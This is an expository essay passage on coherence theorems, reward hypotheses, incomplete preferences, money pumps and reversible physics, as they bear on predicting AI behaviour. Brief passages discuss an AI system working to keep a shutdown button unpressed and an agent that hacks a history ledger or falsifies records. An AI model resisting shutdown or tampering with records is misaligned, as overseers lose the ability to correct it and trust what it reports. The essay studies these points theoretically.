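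### When preferences reduce to a sum of rewards

We can also start from an agent's preferences and ask when they take the form of a discounted sum. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are not enough. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applies them to pairs of a starting state and a policy, and adds three more axioms. The agent must be indifferent between policies that lead to identical courses of events. Its ranking of plans must stay the same before and after it takes an action. And what happens in the very distant future must matter less and less. From these he derives

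U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where Π is the policy the agent follows after action *a*, and E is the average over possible next states. This looks like the Bellman equation, except that the discount Γ may vary with the state and action. It may even exceed 1 in places, provided that discounting wins in the long run.

The variation matters in an example about walking along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can drop down one level at a time but never climb back. Pitis assigns utilities to seven routes. Five of them determine every reward once we fix the discount at 0.9, and those rewards then imply utilities for the other two:

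| Route | Assigned utility | Utility with a fixed discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, drop at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, drop after one step | 70 | 70 |
| High path, drop at every chance | 70 | 70 |
| High path, one step, then drop at every chance | 60 | 60 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

The fixed discount reverses the order of the last two routes, and Pitis shows that every other fixed discount below 1 does too. Yet the assigned utilities satisfy all seven axioms. They are consistent, for example, with a world where staying on the high path gives a reward of 25 and halves the value of everything afterwards, since 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

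Watching a walker that acts optimally would not reveal whether its discount is fixed. Its best plan is to drop at every chance, and a fixed discount of 0.9 recommends the same plan. Pitis proves that for any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any fixed discount, there is a reward that makes this policy optimal. Letting the discount vary affects only how the agent ranks plans it would reject, which matters if real agents often fall short of the best plan.

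Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, order the possible assumptions by strength. With the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone, each trajectory has its own utility, unrelated to the others. If the agent's ranking of possible futures from a state never depends on how it reached that state, each transition has a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, removes the multipliers and leaves a plain sum of rewards. If the agent cares only about where a trajectory starts and ends, the trajectory's utility is the difference between two numbers, one for each of those states. The end-state theorem relies on this last assumption, the strongest of the four, with the starting point fixed.

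*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies an axiom that, added to the usual four, is necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary by transition. The axiom requires that putting the same event before two futures shrinks the strength of an agent's preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event. Without this axiom, the change in utility at each step is still a reward that adds up correctly, but it may depend on the entire history.

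Reasonable preferences can easily violate the axiom. Suppose a tourist wants to see Berkeley and San Jose once each and gets nothing from a repeat visit. At first, a visit to either city is worth 1 to her. After she has seen Berkeley, another visit there is worth 0, while San Jose is still worth 1. The difference in value between the two visits has gone from 0 to 1, which no discount factor can explain because 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0. Her preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and no sequence of trades would exploit them. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) finds a related conflict in gambling for money, where the common assumption that the utilities of separate rounds add up is inconsistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. So an argument that capable agents will avoid exploitation doesn't establish that they maximise a sum of rewards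 on ordinary states and actions.

### What choices reveal about rewards

Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from decisions about work, education and retirement. In their models, a person chooses among a few options in each period, cares about the future, and has tastes that vary at random. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine the preferences in such a model. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an economist also has to assume the discount factor, the distribution of the random tastes, and the present and future value of one reference option. The observed choices then determine the utilities of all the other options. Different assumptions lead to different utilities that fit the data equally well.

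As a consequence, every model of a forward-looking person predicts the same choices as some model of a person who ignores the future, a result Magnac and Thesmar credit to Charles Manski. In the taxi world, counting all later rewards, staying in Berkeley was worth 10 to the passenger who likes it, and riding away was worth 8.29. Suppose we give another passenger these amounts as immediate rewards, do the same for the other two cities, and set her discount factor to 0. She considers only the present hour and makes the same choices. So we can't tell from behaviour in one world whether an agent plans ahead, which is a large part of what people want to know when they ask if an AI system pursues goals.

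Extra assumptions can help identify an agent's discount factor. If an option has the same current value in two situations but leads to different prospects, the difference in behaviour between them carries information about the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that such an assumption doesn't generally yield a single discount factor, but it does rule out some patterns of choice that the unrestricted model allows, so observed choices can contradict the model.

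Cao and colleagues study agents that also get a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its choice probabilities carry more information than a single best action would. If the weight of the bonus, λ, is known, the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

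where *v* can assign any number to each state. In the taxi world there are six rewards, one for each combination of city and action. The policy supplies three independent probabilities, and *v* accounts for the three numbers that remain free.

A second set of observations can remove this freedom. Suppose we observe two agents that are assumed to have the same rewards, but have different discount factors or act in worlds where actions have different effects. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the two cases differ enough, either the rewards are determined up to an added constant or no common reward fits both agents. In the taxi world, a different discount factor is enough. The two passengers supply six probabilities, but only five numbers are unknown, since adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy. The probabilities must therefore satisfy an equation that two randomly chosen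 policies would almost certainly violate. The calculation can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, and it depends on the agents sharing one reward.

### Modelling anything as a utility maximiser

We can model any deterministic policy in one fully observed world as a utility maximiser if rewards can depend on actions. People often respond to coherence arguments by saying that we can model anything this way. That claim is false if rewards depend only on states, as the circling passenger shows, and it can be false if the same reward has to explain behaviour in more than one world.

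Suppose the Berkeley enthusiast chooses by pressing one of two buttons, left to stay and right to ride. She presses left in Berkeley and right elsewhere. This behavior fits both a reward for each hour in Berkeley and a reward for pressing those buttons in those cities. Now suppose an engineer swaps what the buttons do and tells her. If she wants to be in Berkeley, she will press right there and left elsewhere. If she is rewarded for the old button presses, she will keep making them, so she will leave Berkeley at the first opportunity and then stay in San Jose forever.

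The explanations all made the same prediction before the swap, but only one can still hold after it. Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for people who design rewards. Each of several worlds may have a reward that works for a given task, even though no single reward works in all of them. Letting the reward depend on the wiring too, just as it could depend on a taxi receipt, would keep the remark true, because any pair of policies would again fit some reward.

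## When the past matters: worlds that keep records and agents that remember

Even a small record of the past, such as a taxi receipt, can make endless circling optimal. If the final state of a world preserves its whole history, every deterministic policy is optimal for some end-state values, so the coherence condition rules none out. An agent's memory can have the same effect, but only if the agent's values may depend on what it remembers.

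### Two doors and two prize rooms

In the discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader described a building with a front door and a side door. From either door, a visitor can walk to prize room A or prize room B, where the visit ends. A visitor who always goes straight ahead reaches room A from the front door and room B from the side door.

If the final state is just the room, she makes opposite choices between A and B, so the two rooms must be equal in value. There are no other final states, so the theorem excludes her policy. It also excludes the visitor who always turns, but not one who goes to the same room from both doors.

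If the final state also includes the door she used, there are four final states instead of two, and she never faces the same pair of options twice. The reader gave going straight a value of 3, which makes her policy optimal from both doors. Each of the other three policies is optimal for other values.

Even a partial record can stop the theorem from ruling out any policy. Suppose only room B keeps a log of which door people came through, so that the final states are A, "B by the front door" and "B by the side door". Giving these states values of 1, 0 and 2 makes going straight optimal, and values of 1, 2 and 0 make turning optimal. The theorem then excludes no policy, even though the paths from the two doors still merge in room A. Merging paths are necessary but not sufficient for the theorem to rule something out.

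### Worlds in which paths never merge

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes pointed out in the same discussion that the theorem doesn't constrain the agent's behavior if the agent always starts in the same place and the possible courses of events branch like a tree. Whatever the agent does, we can explain it as the only way to reach its final state. We can also prove a stronger result that covers the choices a policy would make in states it never reaches.

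Let π be any deterministic policy in a world where each final state has exactly one possible history. Let *d* be the number of moves in that history that differ from the moves π prescribes, and give the final state the value −*d*. Suppose the agent has departed from π *k* times so far. If it follows π from now on, it ends with −*k*. If it does anything else, it departs at least once more and ends with −(*k* + 1) or less. Following π is therefore strictly better than any alternative in every state.

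The proof relies on each final state having a single history. If two histories with different numbers of departures led to the same final state, the proof would have to give that state two values. The proof still works with several starting points and with chance events, which don't count as departures from the policy. Because π is strictly best, it also satisfies the random-tie rule and the other strict rule from the toy theorem. Only randomising policies can still fail. If an agent always starts in the same place and gives every available move some probability, all its moves must be equally good, so all final states must have the same value.

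We can turn any MDP into a tree by storing the complete history in each state. The ring of three positions, with one decision and 27 policies, illustrates the effect of smaller records. The strict rule in the table requires the final state to be strictly better than any other state the agent could have reached.

| What the final state includes | Final states | Policies excluded under the free-tie rule | Policies excluded under the strict rule |
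|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Position and whether the agent moved | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Position and starting position | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With a single bit of information about the past, the theorem rules out almost nothing. The strict rule still excludes only two policies, always moving forward and always moving back. An agent that always moves forward would need circular preferences: it would have to prefer arriving at 1 to arriving at 2, arriving at 2 to arriving at 0, and arriving at 0 to arriving at 1.

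A record can also let values on the final state reflect what happened earlier. Another question under the toy theorem concerned an agent that cares about both the final state and the state at some intermediate time. If all later states include a copy of the intermediate one, we can express both concerns as values on the final state. Similarly, we could describe the honourable debtor as caring about what a complete and accurate diary will contain on the day he clears his debts.

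This works only if the agent can't change the record. Byrnes imagined an agent that cares about the state of a history ledger on 1 January 2050. It could do whatever it liked for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. If nobody could tamper with the ledger, he would call this a way of building an agent with preferences about trajectories rather than a preference about the distant future.

Suppose both rooms in the two-door building log which door the visitor used, but she can rewrite the entry before she leaves. She goes straight ahead and always leaves the log as it is. In room A, she leaves a true "front" entry when she could change it to "side", and a true "side" entry when she could change it to "front", which reveals that the two entries are equally good there. The same is true in room B. Her choices at the doors then make the rooms equal too, so all four final states have the same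 value and the theorem excludes her. An agent that cares only about final records has no reason to keep them accurate, and it has a reason to falsify them if a false entry is worth more.

### States, trajectories and a very durable book

The AI researcher Richard Ngo reached a similar conclusion about the real world in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cover only preferences at a single moment, so predictions about what an AI does over time need a different definition of coherence, and he considers two. The first requires the agent's choices to fit fixed values on states of the world, with later states counted through the Bellman equation. The second lets the agent assign utility to whole trajectories, which, as Shah had argued, means that no behaviour is incoherent.

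Ngo tests these definitions on a round trip from San Francisco, like the taxi passenger's, in which each of the three rides costs $50. If utility depends on trajectories, the traveller may simply like round trips. Since Yudkowsky treats such a trip as a mistake, he must be assuming that utility depends on states. But no coherence theorem requires utility to depend on states rather than trajectories, and Ngo knows of no compelling argument that very capable agents will care only about states.

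Ngo also thinks that requiring values on states would exclude ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world may never show whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song. She would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Ngo adds that most people care somewhat about how they act, as well as about the results.

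His remaining objection is that the traveller never returns to San Francisco in exactly the same state, since she is older, remembers the trip and may be sunburnt. If these differences count, she never faces the same choice twice, and even requiring her to value only states rules out no behaviour. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call this inconsistent, although only accepting the second offer gives them both an ice cream and the memory of having refused one. But no theorem forbids an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about exactly when some leaves rustled.

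Ngo concludes that the claim about capable agents is substantive only if we sort outcomes by the features people find important and leave out features that extend over time. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead ask how goal-directed an agent is, a question that more openly depends on judgement.

He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, although he still stood by the broad thrust of the essay. One reason to doubt them is that most goals fall somewhere between states and trajectories. If each of a thousand years either has a reader or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, but for the author's goal the state needs to include only the date and whether the run of readers is still unbroken. Many histories therefore lead to the same state, and coherence can still rule out some behavior. Suppose the only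 final states are "unbroken" and "broken". In the last year the author finds a reader if she is living in Paris, but lets the run end if she is living in Rome, where finding one would be just as easy. Her choices fit only values that are equal for the two outcomes. This result assumes that the city itself doesn't matter to her. Ngo is right that such assumptions come from our knowledge of the agent and not from a theorem.

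### Memory inside the agent

So far the record has been part of the world. Suppose instead that both doors open into the same hall, which has no log, and that the visitor chooses a room from there. In the toy theorem, as Wentworth and Lorell note, the agent has no memory apart from the state. A visitor without memory can follow only two deterministic policies, always A or always B, and both are coherent.

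A visitor who remembers which door she used has two more policies. She can go to A after using the front door and to B after the side door, or the reverse. If only the rooms have value, these policies are optimal only if A and B are equally good. Memory by itself therefore gives her more ways to be incoherent. All four policies are coherent only if her values can also depend on the door she remembers.

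Ngo argues that discussions of coherence have to count memories as part of the state. Otherwise, an agent that left a good place to learn about a bad one and then came back would count as incoherent. Memory is also hard to separate firmly from other records. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) uses a well-known philosophical example in which two people are going to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries. Similarly, an agent that learns to remember and one that learns to write notes can achieve the same ends.

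Wentworth discussed agents with memory in an earlier essay, *Why Subagents?*. Such an agent's preferences can be path-dependent. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if he came from Washington, but Boston to New York if he came from Philadelphia. Wentworth suggests splitting New York into two states, one for each route, and doing the same wherever the route affects later preferences. This is the tree construction again, except that it stores only the parts of the past that affect the agent's choices.

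Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Each trade changes the distribution of wealth among the traders, so a market can return to the same prices while holding different assets as a whole. Economists regard markets as very hard to exploit but have also found that a market does not in general have a utility function. He adds that the pressures that make systems hard to exploit, such as competition or evolution, usually do not tend to remove path dependence itself.

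He describes such systems as committees in which every member has a veto. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, they keep whichever topping they already have. A committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, although it may need many members. The woman who kept whatever food she was holding behaves like such a committee, and the toy theorem excludes her policy.

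### Preferences with gaps

The committee violates completeness, because it neither prefers one topping to the other nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that coherence arguments depend on completeness but do not establish it. They concluded that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show how someone with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that are certain to lose money overall, but they restrict only her probabilities. Wald's complete class theorem covers dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

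Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions and that an informal summary can't list them all. He gave a short proof that an agent with a fixed price for every switch between possible worlds must avoid certain preference cycles if nobody can pump money from it. Thornley accepted the proof, but it assumes completeness and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

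We can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but she may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album.

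This seems to expose her to a money pump. She starts with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and then offers her the egg alone for the album. Her preferences allow her to accept both offers, and if she does, she has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley and Hendrycks reply that she can protect herself by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

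If she knows which offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes her act against those preferences. To act against them, she would have to reject one option because it is worse than something she turned down earlier, and take another that is even worse. By transitivity, both would be worse than what she turned down. But then she would have had no reason to turn it down, since she knew which offers would follow.

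Whether the rule forbids a choice depends on what the agent gave up earlier. Anna and Beth each have the album and can swap it for the egg alone. Anna gave up the egg and a dollar for her album, while Beth inherited hers, so the rule forbids Anna to swap but allows Beth to. If the state includes only what they own and what they can get, they are in the same state, and a policy defined on states must treat them alike. If the policy never swaps, it avoids the loss, but it also makes Beth behave as though the album were at least as good as the egg. If it sometimes swaps, Anna will sometimes lose a dollar. An agent can follow the rule in Anna's position and still be free to swap in Beth's only if it remembers something about the past. It can forget a rejected option if it has also rejected a better one, because anything worse than the first is also worse than the second.

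An agent that follows the rule can fail the test for end-state values even though no trader can make it lose anything. Suppose it sometimes chooses the album over the egg alone and sometimes the reverse, and does the same when the egg comes with a dollar. If only final possessions count, the album, the egg alone and the egg with a dollar must all have the same value. If these are the only final states, the theorem excludes the agent.

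### Whether the past can give a reason

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, defends completeness with a money pump of this kind. The argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes this to mean that agents have no memory, and calls it very restrictive.

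Gustafsson, replying to a proposal like Thornley and Hendrycks's rule, denies that memory is the issue. Anna may remember that she once had the egg and a dollar, but she can't have them now, and neither of her present options is worse than the other, so he sees no reason for her to rule out the egg without the dollar. He also objects that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because she could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

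In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accepted that nobody can exploit a person who chooses a plan and sticks to it. But he argued that rationality does not require sticking to a plan, because its requirements apply to each action separately and not to a whole sequence.

Both arguments concern what is rational, whereas coherence arguments about AI predict behaviour from the losses that incoherence would cause. An agent that follows the rule suffers no such losses, whether or not its reasons are sound. Like the toy theorem's assumption that a policy depends only on the present state, decision-tree separability requires an agent to treat two situations alike if the same things can happen from there on. This is a substantial assumption for an agent that can remember.

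### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell credit the AI researcher Nate Soares with persuading him that a committee with vetoes does miss gains, and that its members have a reason to agree in advance to fill the gaps in its preferences. This would be a problem for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems willing to shut down.

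In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza. On a scale from 0 to 4, John rates anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3, while David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better if each gives up a veto, but a fair deal may require them to do so with different probabilities.

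Suppose they expect 60 evenings when they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and 20 evenings when they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. David agrees to give up his veto. John agrees to a random draw with a one-in-three chance that he gives up his for all 60 evenings.

| Pizza | Evenings without the contract | Expected evenings with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 60 | 40 |
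| Anchovy | 20 | 20 |
| Pepperoni | 0 | 20 |

The expected number of anchovy evenings stays the same, and 20 evenings move from mushroom to pepperoni. David's expected total rises from 120 to 140 and John's from 140 to 160. Wentworth and Lorell argue that gains like these are available whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't compare either with a third. Only agents without such gaps have no reason to change, and those agents maximise a utility function.

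The contract doesn't always capture a guaranteed gain. If John keeps his veto, which happens two times out of three, the friends will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy even if they could then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell also point out weaknesses in their argument. It assumes that the friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they have the same beliefs about which offers are coming. If their estimates of what they can trade a pizza for change, they will need a more flexible contract.

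In a comment under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the friends lose out only because they use the veto one trade at a time. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent checks, before making a sequence of trades, whether another available sequence would lead to a result that is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If so, it rejects the worse sequence, and it may choose freely among those that remain. John and David would then trade mushroom for anchovy if they knew they could later trade anchovy for pepperoni. Where no such chain of trades exists, their preferences can stay incomplete.

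Thornley also asked what would motivate the change. An agent that looks ahead can use the Caprice Rule, and one that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it has missed. A designer or a training process could still fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but this doesn't always help. Suppose such an agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved version of A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. The chance that the agent misses an improved version of what it chose is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. To gain from filling the gap, the designer would have to know that one of these situations is more likely than the other.

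Another commenter objected that an agent following the Caprice Rule gradually completes its preferences, because each choice restricts later ones. Thornley accepted that this could happen if the agent faced enough different choices, though it might take a very long time. He also admitted a related problem he had not solved. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, since otherwise it might later choose Y, but an agent with a gap between X and Y has no similar reason to keep the gap.

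In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid guaranteed losses and missed guaranteed gains, even under uncertainty, if they never choose a plan that was strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. He also showed that there are limits on how far this rule can fill the gaps in an agent's preferences when unexpected options appear. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups, then its choice always remains open among at least as many options as there are groups.

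Wentworth objected that such an agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. In Petersen's example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and it sets off towards the hay. From then on we can predict what it will do, and its behaviour fits a utility function that ranks hay above water. Petersen replies that what matters is that both plans were acceptable at the start. To detect this from behaviour, we would need to see the mule go to the water on another occasion and assume that nothing it cared about had changed in between. Wentworth's objection is a good one for an AI system that should leave a shutdown button alone. If the system settles on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then works to keep it unpressed, it hardly helps that the system could have chosen a different plan.

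By 2026, some of the argument had moved from theorems to what people will build. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, posted that May, points out that a utility function can include rules about conduct and memories, such as not having been the first to break off cooperation. For example, a trading system could copy a profit-maximising trader whenever that trader would act legally, and otherwise make no trades. The post accepts that such a system may be harder to train than one that cares only about profit, because profits and losses come in every day, while courts take much longer to decide whether a trade was legal.

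## Reversible worlds: moves that can be undone and physics in full detail

A world can be reversible in two senses, with opposite effects on whether it keeps the kind of record that makes end-state coherence vacuous. An agent has reversible moves if it can always get back to where it was by acting. Returning makes different paths end in the same state, so the toy theorem can rule out some behaviour. A world has reversible dynamics if its complete present state fixes its complete past. No two histories then end in the same state, so the theorem rules out nothing. As far as physicists know, the basic laws of nature are reversible in this second sense.

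### Moves the agent can undo

On the ring of three positions, a step back undoes a step forward. Each action is a one-to-one map of positions. Moving forward takes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, so if we know that the agent just moved forward and where it is now, we know where it was. But if we don't know which action it took, an agent at position 0 may have stayed there, moved forward from 2 or moved back from 1. The theorem could exclude six of the 27 policies because different actions can bring the agent to the same position from different starting positions.

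Paths must merge wherever an agent can both undo its moves and stay put, because moving forward and then back takes as long as staying put twice and ends in the same state.

But being able to undo moves also limits what coherence requires. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, yet any one can be reached from any other in at most 20 turns. Suppose someone has a thousand turns, may skip any of them, and cares only about the final arrangement. Whatever she does with the first 980, she can still reach the arrangement she wants. Under the free-tie rule, even turning one face back and forth 980 times is optimal for any values she might have, so the theorem can rule out behavior only in the last 20 turns.

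In a reversible world, an agent loses nothing by going in circles unless it permanently uses up something it wants to keep, so a money pump needs such a loss. The taxi passenger can undo any ride with two more, but she can't get back the hours she spends away from Berkeley. Ngo's traveller is $150 poorer after each lap. The pizza customer gets her mushroom slice back after three swaps, but not her cent. If the trader had to return the money whenever she asked, she could swap all day and then reclaim it.

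Many real moves can be undone, but at a cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, measures this cost for actions with uncertain effects. For each effect an action may have, the measure is the lowest worst-case cost among policies that restore the conditions the action required. Sometimes there is no finite bound, because every policy that is sure to work may have to repeat some of its steps. This cost matters for coherence arguments because an agent that takes a pointless detour loses at most the cost of undoing it, so the agent has little reason to avoid detours when that cost is low.

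### Nine combinations and three positions

Now suppose the ring has reversible dynamics. The agent can be in any of three positions and take any of three actions, which makes nine combinations. If the state after the move must determine both the earlier position and the action, each combination must lead to a different state. Three positions are not enough for this, so the action must leave a record somewhere.

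A record with three possible values is enough, such as a note of the last action. If the agent is at position 1 and just moved forward, it started at 0. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), the physicist Charles Bennett writes this kind of operation as *y* := *y* + *x*, where *x* and *y* are stored numbers. Here *y* is the agent's position and *x* is its action (−1, 0 or +1), with addition going round the ring. The operation is reversible because *x* still holds the action afterwards, so subtracting *x* from *y* restores the old position. The agent needs a new place to store its next action, because overwriting the first action would erase the record of that move.

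After two recorded moves there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 end states, one for each starting position and pair of actions, and exactly one path leads to each. A policy must specify an action for each of the three starting states and each of the nine states after the first move, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 deterministic policies. As in any world where paths never merge, each policy is the best one for some end-state values, so the theorem excludes none. If the state is only the position, two moves allow 729 policies, and the theorem excludes the 162 whose last move takes the three positions to three different positions.

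After a hundred moves there are 3¹⁰¹ (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸) end states, but a record of all hundred actions fits into 20 bytes.

A permanent record also means that the agent can no longer undo its moves. It can return to position 0, but the record of its leaving remains. Changes to everyday objects often can't be undone either, but they can turn different objects into nearly the same thing. For example, nobody can unburn a letter, and many different letters leave much the same ash.

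### Where the record goes

The physical world seems to resemble the ring with a record. *Back to the Future* (2018), which argues for reversible computing, stresses that all the most fundamental laws of physics are reversible. In quantum mechanics the corresponding property is unitarity, which implies that two different states never evolve into the same one. Physicists who believe that measurements randomly collapse a quantum state would make an exception for measurements.

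Computers nevertheless merge paths all the time. Setting a memory cell to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states of the memory into one. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that this has a physical cost, because the lost distinction has to go somewhere, usually into heat. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), an operation that takes *n* equally likely states to *m* equally likely ones must release heat of at least

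kT ln(n/m)

Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For erasing one bit, *n* is 2 and *m* is 1. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) puts the minimum at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and notes that modern computers use about a billion times as much. Wiping the record of one move on the ring reduces nine equally likely states to three, which releases at least kT ln 3, or about 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than the average kinetic energy of an air molecule.

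Bennett describes how two paths merge in a machine. Suppose a sliding part can be on the left or right of a barrier, so that its position stores one bit. When the barrier disappears, the part has twice as much room, and entropy rises by k ln 2, as when a gas leaks into an empty container the same size as its own. The machine then pushes the part back into a space of the original size, which takes work and warms the surroundings. The part ends up in the same place whichever side it started on, but how the surrounding molecules end up moving depends on the starting side.

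Paths can merge without anyone deleting anything. Bennett points out that a program merges paths when two of its branches return to the same instruction, since that instruction then has two possible predecessors. The two-door building has the same structure when both doors lead to one prize room.

The complete physical state still contains the information about the past. Michael Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, explains that warm surroundings continually scramble the information they receive. Observers who can't predict the molecules' exact motion can no longer connect that information with anything else, so it is lost to them. When we say that two histories on the ring end in the same state, we are therefore describing the world by positions and leaving out the molecules.

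An agent could avoid producing this heat. Bennett notes that any deterministic computation can run as a series of reversible steps if it may save a copy of its input. But the saved input is a record of where the agent started, so the past leaves a trace either in the agent's memory or, as heat, in the air around it.

### Agents made of physics

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses its actions from outside the physical state, but a real agent's brain or processor is part of that state. If the laws are deterministic, the complete state of the agent and its surroundings has exactly one successor, so there is no alternative to compare with what the agent does. The graph used to test end-state values then has no arrows, and the theorem rules out nothing, whether or not histories merge.

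An agent has options only when we describe the world in less detail. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012) that even if the complete state of the world allows only one future, the coarser state of an agent and its surroundings can be consistent with several. For example, "the agent is at position 0" covers a vast number of detailed states. In some, the agent is about to move forward, and in others it is about to stay.

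Carlo Rovelli's *Agency in Physics* (2020) gives a similar account. It treats an agent as a system whose physical workings we describe only in part. The possible courses of events are then the same before a choice and differ after it, and each is compatible with many detailed histories. A choice among *N* options generates log₂ *N* bits of information, and Rovelli argues that entropy must rise to compensate. For three options this is about 1.6 bits, or k ln 3 in units of entropy, the same as for erasing the record of one move on the ring.

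In Rovelli's model of a choice, a hot body occasionally touches one part of a colder body. Heat usually flows into that part, making it briefly warmer than the others. Someone who observes only the temperatures sees one of *N* possible outcomes and couldn't have predicted which. If both bodies had the same temperature, there would be no choice in this sense. The hot body has no goals, so a system can have options in Rovelli's sense without having anything like preferences.

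Other philosophers doubt that List's options are enough for free will. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism does rule out alternatives for the agent, given assumptions that List accepts. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, find List's model formally consistent but philosophically inadequate.

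We don't need to settle this in order to use a coherence theorem. Listing a chess program's legal moves is useful even if its code and inputs determine which one it will play. But a revealed preference is a claim about what an agent chose when it could have had something else. If "could have" makes sense only in a coarse description, the revealed preferences we find will depend on which description we use.

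### A preference about a little finger

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* doubted that saying an agent has preferences about future states rules out much. The commenter argued that if someone cares which path she takes to an outcome, the path will probably make some difference to the final state.

Steve Byrnes agreed that this is technically true, because the laws of physics are unitary. He gave the example of a preference never to use one's little finger. With perfect knowledge of the present and unlimited computing power, we could restate it as a preference about the state of the world on 1 January 2050, but the restatement would be an absurdly long list of conditions on the exact speeds of individual air molecules.

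We can construct such a preference by taking each complete physical state the world could be in on that date, running the laws of physics backwards from it, and checking whether the finger ever moved. We assign the state a utility of 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't. Someone who never uses the finger then maximises a utility function over final states. The same method works for never telling a lie, or for driving in circles every Tuesday.

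Byrnes considered this an "irrelevant technicality". He argued that, as far as anyone can measure, the real world is full of different ways to reach the same result. Wentworth replied that the toy theorem applies only to an agent that observes the entire state at every step. No real agent can observe the world in enough detail for microscopic reversibility to matter, so a proper treatment would need a partially observed model, or POMDP.

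Wentworth is right that the toy theorem is the wrong model for such an agent, but this doesn't show that coherence would rule out more in a better model. Someone can keep her finger still without observing a single molecule, and people often care about things they will never see. Suppose the record of the last move on the ring is sealed in a box the agent can't open. An agent that always moves forward is still optimal if a record of a forward move is worth 1 and any other record is worth 0. To exclude its policy, we have to assume that the record has no value to the agent, not just that the agent can't read it.

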